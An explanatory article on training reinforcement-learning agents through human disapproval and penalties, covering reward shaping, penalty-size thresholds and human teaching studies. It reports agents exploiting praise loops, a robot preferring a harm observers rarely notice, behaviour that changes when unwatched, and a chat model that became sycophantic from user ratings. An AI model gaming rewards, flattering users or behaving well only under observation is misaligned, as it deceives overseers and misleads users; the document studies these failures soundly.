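# Teaching an AI agent through human disapproval, and whether it learns that a harmful action is wrong

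## What does it mean to teach an agent by disapproval?

Teaching an agent by disapproval means changing how a program behaves by signalling that something it did was bad. An agent here is a program that chooses actions and that people train to choose better ones. It may steer a robot, play a game or write replies in a chat window, and the disapproval may be a number subtracted from its score, a spoken "no" or a click on a thumbs-down. For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels from the street to a front door, along a paved path that bends around a flowerbed. If the robot cuts straight across the flowerbed, it delivers the parcel early but flattens a row of tulips, and the owner says "no". That "no" has to change the route the robot chooses tomorrow, but it is far from obvious which route it will choose instead.

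The usual machinery for this is reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set out the standard formal picture. At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot, its position, its load and whatever its camera shows). It takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function turns that step into a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each available action. Training searches for the policy with the highest return on average, where the return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones counting for less:

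G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step from now is worth compared with the same reward now. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If the shortcut takes five steps and the path takes eight, the shortcut's return is 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6, and the path's is 10 × 0.9⁷, about 4.8. The robot tramples the tulips because the shortcut has the higher return and trampling them doesn't reduce it.

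Reward shaping means adding extra rewards or penalties to the task's own reward to guide learning. A designer can write these into the program before training begins, such as "minus 3" for every step a robot takes on soil. Alternatively, a person can watch the robot as it learns and give positive or negative signals about its actions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this human-in-the-loop approach, which is often used because the task's own reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn quickly. Sometimes nobody has written a task reward, and the person's judgements are the only source of reward.

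People have trained software this way since about 2000. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program in the online text world LambdaMOO that users could "reward" or "punish" by typing those words. Between May and October 2000, 254 users did so 3,171 times, and Cobot learned to behave accordingly for those with clear preferences. The thesis *Learning from human-generated reward* later formalized the problem and offered an algorithm for it, TAMER. A later algorithm, COACH, learned from trainers who scolded or praised a virtual dog. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of behaviours instead of scoring single ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), traces the development from that work to InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2022. InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning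 from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network that predicts people's ratings supplies the reward. With 1.3 billion parameters, it outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Since then, AI models have taken over part of the judging, and research on training with written feedback has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred.

### What each form of disapproval carries

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. The most useful dimension here is the person's intent. People can evaluate ("bad"), instruct ("take the path") or describe ("planted ground is off limits"). They can also react without meaning to teach, such as by grimacing. Disapproval is mostly evaluative feedback, in which the person judges what the agent did but doesn't tell it what to do instead.

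That omission can be measured. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a verdict of good or bad carries one bit of information, while naming the right action out of eight carries three. A robot that can move in eight directions and is told only that north was bad still has seven left to try. But much of the appeal of teaching by disapproval is that the critic needs to know less than someone who names the right action. Anyone can see that the tulips are flat without knowing how to drive the robot. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes perform at a level the coach could never reach.

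The forms differ widely in what other information they give the agent. A designer's fixed penalty is the most dependable because it applies whenever the program detects the condition. It also has a size, so training can weigh it against the value of a fast delivery. But it leaves out everything the designer did not think to list. A penalty of "minus 3 for every step on soil" does not cover the seedlings in trays on the patio, and the number does not refer to plants at all.

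A trainer who calls out "bad" as the robot drives can object to things that no designer foresaw, but it can be hard to work out what the objection was about. Cobot's software credited each reward or punishment to the latest action Cobot had taken unprompted. But Cobot also answered when users spoke to it, and when some of them punished an answer, the software applied the penalty to an unrelated action. Silence was even harder to interpret. Users gave roughly one reward or punishment for every twenty of the 63,123 actions in the experiment, and satisfied users tended to stop giving any. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which Isbell and colleagues attributed to habits like this rather than growing dissatisfaction. When feedback is optional, a system can treat silence as agreement, as Metz and colleagues note, but the owner may have been away at work.

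Blocking an action is the only form of disapproval that prevents the immediate harm. The owner presses a stop button, or a software fence rejects any route over the flowerbed. Metz and colleagues treat an intervention as another binary signal, which records whether the person stepped in. Bignold and colleagues class advice to avoid an action as informative, because it can work before the agent has acted. They see a drawback in this, since an agent that never tries an action cannot discover that the warning was mistaken, and a bad warning may permanently keep it from finding the best policy. For harmful actions, the more serious risk seems to be that the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. Unless training also records the blocked action as something to avoid, the agent's policy need not change, and the robot may head for the flowerbed once someone removes the fence.

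Disapproval can also take the form of a lower rank in a comparison. The owner watches recordings of two trips and picks the better one. This only orders the two trips, so one still wins even if both crossed the flowerbed. If the losing trip crossed the flowerbed, scraped the gate and took longer, the ranking does not show why the owner ranked it lower. Many comparisons can separate these causes if the recordings vary in the right ways, but a single comparison cannot express "never do this".

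A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply resembles the trainer's "bad", except that the user didn't have to give it. Metz and colleagues suggest reading such optional clicks as signs of a strong reaction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". The reply may have been false, rude, or true but unwelcome, and the click doesn't show which. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used to train an update of GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so others may also have contributed, but its early assessment was that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

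Written criticism can carry far more information than a reward. Reward-based training of language models typically uses about one bit per attempt, according to Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, whereas a sentence or two can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. Criticism can also name the harm, as in an example from Metz and colleagues where a household robot's owner objects that the way it handled a duster could have damaged some delicate glasses. Whether the agent retains anything about the glasses depends on the training method. Tayal and colleagues distinguish criticism that redirects a single attempt without changing the model from criticism that changes the model itself. Even in the latter case, methods range from keeping the full text to reducing it to one preference score, which doesn't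 include the reason for the objection.

### Four tests of what the agent has learned

The robot could learn many different lessons from a single "no". It might come to avoid this flowerbed, or soil, or damage to plants, or crossing the bed while the owner is in the garden. If the owner is in the garden tomorrow, the robot will take the same path whichever of these it learned. The four tests below use situations in which these lessons lead to different behaviour.

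1. The stopping test: does the agent stop the act in the place where it drew the penalty? The robot meets the same bed with a similar parcel and takes the path.
2. The same-harm test: does it avoid other acts that cause the same harm? The seedlings on the patio are a good case, because there is no bed to recognise and no soil under the wheels.
3. The no-penalty test: does it hold back when no penalty can follow? The owner is away and the camera is off.
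4. The counterweight test: does it give the harm weight when the task pulls the other way, including in cases unlike any it has met? The parcel is late, the reward for speed has doubled, and a fallen branch blocks the path.

An agent can pass the stopping test and fail the others. The no-penalty test is useful only if the robot can tell whether anyone is watching. If it can't, it will behave the same either way, and its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could tell. The counterweight test allows the robot to cause harm when something more important is at stake. If the parcel is an inhaler and the person at the door cannot breathe, the robot should drive over the tulips. A robot that takes the long way round has learned a rigid rule, or a penalty so large that nothing outweighs it.

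The no-penalty test follows an idea from developmental psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg held that young children more or less equate wrong acts with punished ones. From the 1970s, Elliot Turiel challenged this by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Nucci's *Social Domain Theory* reports an interview with a four-year-old who had just seen a boy hit another child too hard. She said hitting would be wrong even without a rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry," but being noisy would be fine without one. Psychologists call this the moral–conventional distinction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children in the classic studies drew it by their fourth birthday.

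More recent evidence is less clear. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 four-year-olds whether acts would be okay if the teacher allowed them. The children said "not okay" about 70% of the time for acts such as hitting and about 64% of the time for breaches such as wearing pajamas to school, and the difference was not reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment by Shaun Nichols in which people objected to a dinner guest spitting in his own water glass even if the host permitted it, which suggests that disgust can produce the same pattern as concern about harm. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, so they may have been objecting to harm. Objecting to an act even when no rule forbids it is therefore some evidence of a moral judgement, but not proof.

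The parallel with agents is also loose. Turiel asked people to imagine that the rule was gone, while the no-penalty test removes only the penalty. The flowerbed is still off limits when the owner is away. Turiel's work does give a reason not to treat a penalty as the mark of a moral wrong. He and his colleagues chose not to use questions about punishment to distinguish moral breaches from conventional ones, because people punish both. Likewise, a designer might subtract 3 for crushing tulips and 3 for parking in the wrong bay, and the robot would receive the same number each time.

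All four tests measure behaviour. A robot that passed them all might have something we could reasonably call a belief that crushing tulips is wrong, or it might only have a policy that gives plant damage the right weight in the right places. Watching it drive won't show which. Philosophers spent decades trying to define what makes a human judgement a moral one and reached no consensus, so the question is probably no easier for machines. An experiment can, however, establish whether the agent spares seedlings when nobody has penalised it for crushing them and nobody is there to do so.

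## When does a penalty make a harmful action a bad choice for the agent?

A penalty keeps the delivery robot off the tulips only if it changes which route has the highest return. Some penalties are too small to do that, and others cancel out over the whole trip, however large they are. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified the form of penalty that always cancels. The paper's aim was to let designers add hints to a reward without accidentally changing the task, but its result also shows which hints can't be used to forbid anything.

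### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the designer thinks that state is. For the robot, it could be minus the distance to the front door. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds an extra reward to the task's own:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted extras add up like this:

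[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain (a telescoping sum). If the trip never ends, the factor γⁿ shrinks the last potential to zero. If it does end, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends only on where the agent starts, so every route gains or loses the same amount and the best route stays the best. The whole ranking of policies by return also stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note.

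Such shaping doesn't change the task, but it can still help because an untrained agent doesn't know the returns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that the shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better initial guesses of each action's value.

Suppose the owner wants to protect the tulips and gives every square of the flowerbed a potential of −5, with all other squares at 0 and no discounting. The robot loses 5 when it drives onto the bed and gets the 5 back when it drives off the other side, so the shortcut's total return doesn't change. The robot may avoid the bed early in training, but once it has learned the true returns it will take the shortcut as before. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward of another form can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about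 the task. To forbid a harmful action that the task reward favours, the designer therefore needs a penalty that is large enough and that the agent doesn't get back.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the shortcut has a return of 10 and the paved path a return of 7. If the robot loses P every time it crosses the bed, the shortcut is worth 10 − P, and the path becomes the better choice once P is more than 3. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives the general rule: the penalty must exceed the difference between the best return available by breaking the rule and the best return available by keeping it. (Shen also trained a language model with such a penalty, and it came to break the rules less often.)

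This assumes that someone notices the harm every time. If the owner notices with probability p, the robot loses only pP on average, so the condition becomes:

pP > (best harmful return) − (best harmless return)

If the owner notices one crossing in four, P must exceed 3 ÷ ¼ = 12. A penalty of 11 leaves the shortcut worth 10 − 2.75 = 7.25, which is still more than the path's 7, while a penalty of 13 reduces it to 6.75. If the owner notices one crossing in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 300, and if nobody notices, no penalty is large enough.

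The probability p depends on how the robot does the harm, and it may have several ways to do it. Say it can also take a longer route across the bed, behind a hedge, for a return of 9, and the owner notices only one in twenty of these crossings. A penalty of 13 then lowers the expected return of the hidden crossing to 9 − 13/20 = 8.35. The penalty makes the open crossing a bad choice, but the hidden crossing, which also damages the bed, is now the best choice. To make the path the best of the three, the penalty would have to exceed 2 ÷ (1/20) = 40.

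The returns can change too. If the owner doubles the reward for deliveries, the shortcut is worth 20 and the path 14. The gap is now 6, so the penalty for an open crossing has to exceed 24. If the penalty stays at 13, a robot that used to stay on the path would do better to cross the bed, which is one way to fail the counterweight test.

Delay weakens a penalty as well, because discounting shrinks it. If γ is 0.9 and the owner's "no" comes ten steps after the crossing, it counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its face value. The threshold of 12 becomes about 34. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, allow for this with the example of a car that is already going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The harm has become unavoidable, but the penalty comes only at the collision. They assume that the designer can list the harmful states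 and that, once harm is unavoidable, it follows within H steps. From then on the agent loses C at every step. In a world without randomness, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards the task can give in one step. The formula compares the most profitable unsafe behaviour with the least profitable safe one, so the designer doesn't need to know the actual returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, C must exceed 0.11 if the collision follows within one step and 1.87 if it may take ten.

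When the agent can't fully control what happens, the threshold rises again. Suppose the owner notices all damage, but the robot's wheels slip so badly that it crushes tulips on 80% of trips along the path, compared with 100% of trips over the bed. Taking the path avoids the penalty on only one trip in five, so P must exceed 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 instead of 3. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) builds a general threshold from this effect and the length of the task. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid containing lava, and a random move sometimes replaced the agent's choice. As random moves became more frequent, the agent needed a larger penalty to prefer the longer, safer routes.

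In practice the designer rarely knows these returns or probabilities. According to *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), designers either pick a fixed penalty by rule of thumb or let the training program adjust it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as the difference between the best and worst returns it has come to expect. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues use repeated disapproval instead. A user watches the agent's best runs at intervals during training and marks the parts that look wrong, and the penalty for a behaviour grows each time the user marks it again. The user doesn't have to know the threshold, but the agent goes on misbehaving until the penalty reaches it.

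### What badly set penalties teach instead

A penalty changes the value of everything the agent could do, including doing nothing. Gajcin and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent got +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step forward, with no penalty for turning on the spot. If the goal is four steps away, the agent loses 4 points walking there and gains 1 for arriving, for a total of −3. Turning on the spot earns 0. The trained agent kept turning and never reached the goal, because the step penalty had made the whole task a bad choice. Gajcin and colleagues had set the reward wrongly on purpose, to test whether a user's feedback could correct it.

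An agent can also escape criticism by ending the task. In an example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, every step gives a reward of −1. The safe goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the task is one step away. Going to the goal yields −2 and going to the unsafe state yields −1, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. This changes only when entering it gives a reward below −2. An owner who grumbles at the robot throughout each delivery could have the same problem if driving into the pond ends both the delivery and the grumbling.

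Praise can go wrong in a different way, by creating a positive reward cycle in which the agent can return to an earlier state and collect the same praise again. Repeating the praised step for ever is then worth more than finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, found this when they gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned an extra 1. With their discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth a little over 30, nearly all of it praise, while stepping right, then left, then right again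 for ever is worth about 50. The agent found such a cycle and got worse at reaching the goal as training went on.

Someone trying to prevent harm can create the same problem. If the owner praises the robot each time it backs off the flowerbed, the robot can earn more praise by driving onto the bed again. The robot gains nothing from this cycle if the penalty for driving onto the bed is at least as large as the praise for backing off. Potential-based shaping applies such a penalty automatically, because the agent loses as much by moving away from a promising state as it gains by moving towards it. Experiments with human teachers have shown that they also set up reward cycles without meaning to.

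A program acting as the teacher can make the same mistake. In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, Reid (2020) had a trained program teach a beginner to hunt prey on a grid. The beginner learned better when the teacher penalised only the worst available move, but barely learned when the teacher also rewarded the best one. Reid guessed that the beginner had stopped hunting and kept returning to places where the teacher had once rewarded it.

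### Why a very large penalty is not a complete cure

In theory, a designer can sometimes set a very large penalty, such as a million, instead of calculating how large it needs to be. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied systems without randomness and proved that, wherever failure is avoidable, some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid it, and any larger penalty does too. In practice, they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work better, because an enormous one can make the learning problem numerically unstable and keep the agent from exploring.

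The agent may never receive the full penalty. Some training programs clip every reward to the range between −1 and 1 to keep learning steady, so a penalty of 12 and a penalty of 12,000 both become a penalty of 1. Others rescale rewards according to how much they vary, so a few enormous penalties can shrink the difference between a return of 10 and a return of 7 to almost nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes such rescaling among the features of modern training that affect whether the theoretical guarantees still hold.

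Large penalties also make learning noisy. The program uses a sample of trips to estimate how to change the policy. If one trip in a hundred does harm and the penalty is 1,000, a sample of 100 trips may contain zero, one or two harmful trips, making the average penalty per trip 0, 10 or 20. The policy can swing back and forth as this average varies between samples. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents under safety constraints, names this as a common problem with large penalties, along with excessive caution.

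The excessive caution comes partly from false alarms. Suppose the owner wrongly blames the robot on one trip in a hundred along the path. A penalty of 13 then lowers the path's return only from 7 to 6.87, but a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to −3, so the robot does better by staying in its dock. Even without false alarms, a larger penalty can slow learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty for simulated robots, the robots broke the safety rules less often but took longer to learn their tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their agents became very risk-averse, and suggest scaling penalties to the severity of the harm, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

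Some agents will still occasionally choose the harmful action. Many training methods add a bonus for varied choices, known as entropy regularisation, to keep the agent exploring. The best policy under such a bonus gives every action some probability, with less for actions that have lower returns. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then has exactly the same effect as a ban. For example, if the robot chooses between the two routes with a bonus of standard strength and the owner notices every crossing, a penalty of 5 leaves about a 12% chance of the shortcut, and a penalty of 13 reduces this to about 1 in 22,000. The most likely action is harmless once the penalty passes a finite threshold, so a designer can remove the remaining risk by having the finished robot always take its most likely action.

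All these thresholds describe the best possible policy, which training only approximates. A penalty of the right size makes the harmful action a bad choice in the designer's calculations, but the agent still has to learn this from the cases it encounters. The 2026 navigation paper warns that a learned policy may break its constraints despite the penalty, especially in situations unlike those in its training.

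### Advice that cannot change the task

People rarely express disapproval as a potential. They say "not there" or "bad", and adding these comments directly to the reward may create a reward cycle or change the best policy in some other way. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into potential-based shaping. While the agent learns its task, the program learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), one for each action in each state. It trains them on the advice with the sign reversed, so Φ comes to estimate the negative of the total future praise. The agent receives the change in Φ from one step to the next as extra reward, which on average equals the original advice.

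The guarantee seemed to follow from the telescoping sum. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, −Φ is also zero at the start of training, and the shaping should have no lasting effect. With good advice, the agent on the 20-by-20 grid escaped the cycle and learned faster than an agent without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw five years later. The agent keeps making decisions throughout training, and for a decision at time t the sum is minus the value of Φ at that time. By then Φ is no longer zero, and it differs from one action to another. The agent therefore ranks its actions by their task value plus the praise it expects to follow, just as it would if the program had added the advice directly, so bad advice can still change what it learns. They showed this in a grid of four squares with an adviser that rewarded every step away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest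 route, even when they made it explore more.

Adding Φ back whenever the agent chose an action repaired the method. The agent then found the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice now slowed it down. An alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps advice out of the reward. The advice instead influences the agent's choices directly, with a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of rounds. In tests, PIES reached the best policy even with bad advice, and good advice sped up learning.

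This success is a problem for an owner who objects to flattened tulips. Under PIES, the owner's "no" would keep the robot off the flowerbed at first, but as the weight of the advice fell to zero, the robot would go back to the shortcut, because the task reward still favours it. Such methods treat a person's comments as hints about how to do the task, and they keep bad hints from changing which policy is best. But someone who objects to a harmful action often means that the task reward itself is wrong. In that case, the objection has to change the best policy, so the designer has to add a permanent penalty to the reward, large enough to outweigh what the agent gains from the harmful action.

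## How do people use disapproval when they teach?

People choose their feedback based on how they expect the learner to use it. An owner who calls "no" to a robot in the tulips does this without calculating how large the penalty has to be, as a designer could. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested two ideas about what people expect. The first is that people use feedback as reinforcement, giving praise and scolding as incentives because they expect the learner to seek one and avoid the other. The second is that people use feedback as communication, expecting the learner to work out what they want. For example, parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet may expect him to conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using it must be right because it pleased them.

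### A learner for each idea

Ho and colleagues described one kind of learner to match each idea. A reward-maximising learner adds up feedback like any other reward. It values an action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = f + γ × (best return available from the next state)

where f is the teacher's feedback. An action-signalling learner instead uses Bayes' rule to guess which policy the teacher has in mind:

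P(π\* | feedback so far) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

Here π\* is a policy the teacher might want, and P(π\*) is how probable the learner thought it was before any feedback. Each later factor is the probability that a teacher who wanted π\* would have given the observed response to a particular action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the delivery robot initially treats it as equally likely that the owner wants the path or the shortcut. It also assumes that owners say "no" to 90% of wrong moves and 10% of right ones. After one "no" on the flowerbed, the probability that the owner wants the path is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, and after a second it is about 99%. The robot uses each "no" as evidence of what the owner wants, so the "no" doesn't need a size that outweighs the gain from a fast delivery. But the formula only estimates what the owner wants.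 The robot acts on that estimate because its designers built it to do what the owner wants.

A reward-maximising learner and an action-signalling learner behave alike when there is only one choice to make, since both drop an action that brings a scolding. They behave differently in longer tasks, where a teacher can create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that earns more praise than blame each time the learner completes it. The reward-maximising learner will repeat the loop forever, while the action-signalling learner will still work out the intended route. If people keep creating such loops, they probably do not think of their feedback as an incentive.

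### Training virtual dogs

In the experiments, a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three yard and has to reach the house in the top right. The four tiles in the bottom right are a garden, and the correct route around it is up, up, right, right. If a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, the dog can go up, up and right, cut down through two garden tiles, and step left out of the garden to where it started. It earns four praises, including one for leaving the garden, and two scoldings.

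In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs take a single step. They responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through "Bad dog", nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats. Of the 39 people whose data were usable, 36 created at least one loop of steps that earned a dog more reward than punishment. Ho and colleagues judged this partly by the participants' own opinions about dogs, since 35 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. The lap through the garden earned 1.20 on average, with treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), the first report of this experiment, found only one person whose feedback followed the reward-maximising pattern.

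Most participants followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second strategy, which they called state training. It seems closer to what the tulip owner is doing, because it marks which ground is allowed without specifying a route. It also lets a reward-maximising dog collect praise by pacing up and down the path.

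The mixed scale may have confused people, because shocks and treats look like incentives while scolding and praise look like messages. A second version gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group, so people evidently used shocks much as they used scolding.

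A teacher might also praise generously at first and withdraw the praise once the dog has learned. To check, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got, and later walked the lap through the garden. After two days of perfect behaviour, the lap still earned an average of 0.67 from 37 teachers. In a longer version with 41 teachers and seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, too little to distinguish from zero. This second result is the weakest part of the evidence that teachers use feedback to communicate, because teachers using it as an incentive would also cut back on praise. But praise for correct steps never disappeared, and a teacher trying to discourage the lap could have made its total clearly negative.

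In the third set of experiments, the learners actually responded to people's feedback. There were three versions, each with 180 people, and each person trained one of six learning programs over ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised reward and two were action-signalling. Depending on the version, the learner was a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. In simulations, all six programs learned the task from an artificial teacher that punished entering the garden or walking backwards and rewarded only reaching the house.

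Teachers succeeded with the action-signalling programs but often failed with the reward-maximising ones, which stayed on the path collecting praise and didn't go into the house. Programs that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that earned praise. The teachers could see this happening but did not reduce their praise. In the first version, they praised the programs that planned ahead slightly more. In the second, they praised reward-maximising dogs more than action-signalling dogs for the later steps along the path, but their feedback to the two kinds of child did not detectably differ.

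These results may also mean that people expect the learner to respond to incentives but to be short-sighted. A learner that cares only about the next response would never discover a loop. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people online to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles. They proved that an ideal teacher would need the same number of steps on average whatever the learner's discount factor, which sets how much it values future reward. But people taught more efficiently when the discount factor was small. The paper also showed that a simple action-signalling learner is equivalent to one that ignores future reward.

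The participants who thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises presumably did not imagine it as completely short-sighted. But a dog could like a bundle of praise without planning a lap to get it, so the two readings are hard to separate. On both readings, people use feedback to judge the step the learner has just taken, and they don't keep track of the total.

### Teaching a robot to bake

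The dog trainers had to choose a response after every step, even if it was to do nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) let people decide when to respond. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, and they could click on an object to show what the message was about. Sophie ran a standard reward-maximising algorithm. All but one participant successfully taught it the task.

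On average, 69.8% of a person's messages were positive. Most participants already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some participants said they thought the robot would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have felt bad about sending negative messages, or stopped sending them because Sophie showed no immediate reaction. In the first dog experiment, the program prompted participants after every step, and they used punishment about as much as reward. When nothing prompts people to respond, a learner may receive less disapproval than its behaviour warrants.

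People also used the messages to steer what the robot would do next. Fifteen of the 18 sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with these objects, so the messages made sense only as hints to pick them up. Some participants said they had also tried to point out objects to avoid. A standard algorithm cannot represent a message about the future, so it applies the message to what has just happened. If the owner says "no" as the delivery robot turns from the path towards the tulips, the program may penalise the robot for being on the path. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) adapted the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and it learned significantly better on several measures.

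Teachers changed how they gave feedback as they got to know the robot. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected teachers to tire of giving feedback, as Cobot's users seemed to. Participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though the improvement showed only later. Many also tried clicking on objects but stopped when it seemed to make no difference, and the algorithm did in fact ignore which object they clicked.

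This looks inconsistent with the dog trainers who kept praising a dog that was exploiting them. The groups may have differed because Sophie's teachers only had to see that a button did nothing, while the dog trainers had to work out that their own praise was keeping the dog out of the house. But the kitchen study was small, and its participants reported more experience with machine learning than the researchers considered average, so they may have been unusually good at guessing how the robot worked.

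### Punishment as a message between people

People seem to understand punishment in a similar way when the learner is human. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to be as effective as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected more learning when the message was easier to infer. These findings are mostly about people's expectations, so a harmless punishment could still work less well than they think.

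*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes a study by Molnar and colleagues (2020) in which participants could reduce an unfair partner's bonus. Participants were willing to choose a milder punishment if the partner would also read the reason for it, so an explanation could apparently replace some of the penalty.

People can also take the punisher's motives into account when they interpret a punishment. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies. In one, an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". Participants did not know whether daxing was bad, and they generally judged it more wrong if the authority punished it. The effect was weaker when the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice,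 or when participants already had information about how harmful the act was. A reward-maximising learner makes neither adjustment. It would treat a penalty from a spiteful neighbour the same as an equal penalty from the owner.

The two ways of learning also lead to different behaviour after the teacher has gone. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) imagine a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing clearly after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, because he has come to find it satisfying. A learner that valued clear sentences only for the praise should gradually stop writing them. The paper concludes that feedback works best as information about how valuable an action is. The delivery robot might avoid the flowerbed because the owner objects to crushed tulips, or because it has been penalised for crossing. Only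 the second reason disappears when the penalties stop. The student is a thought experiment, though, and people do sometimes behave well only while someone is watching.

### When a message arrives as a cost

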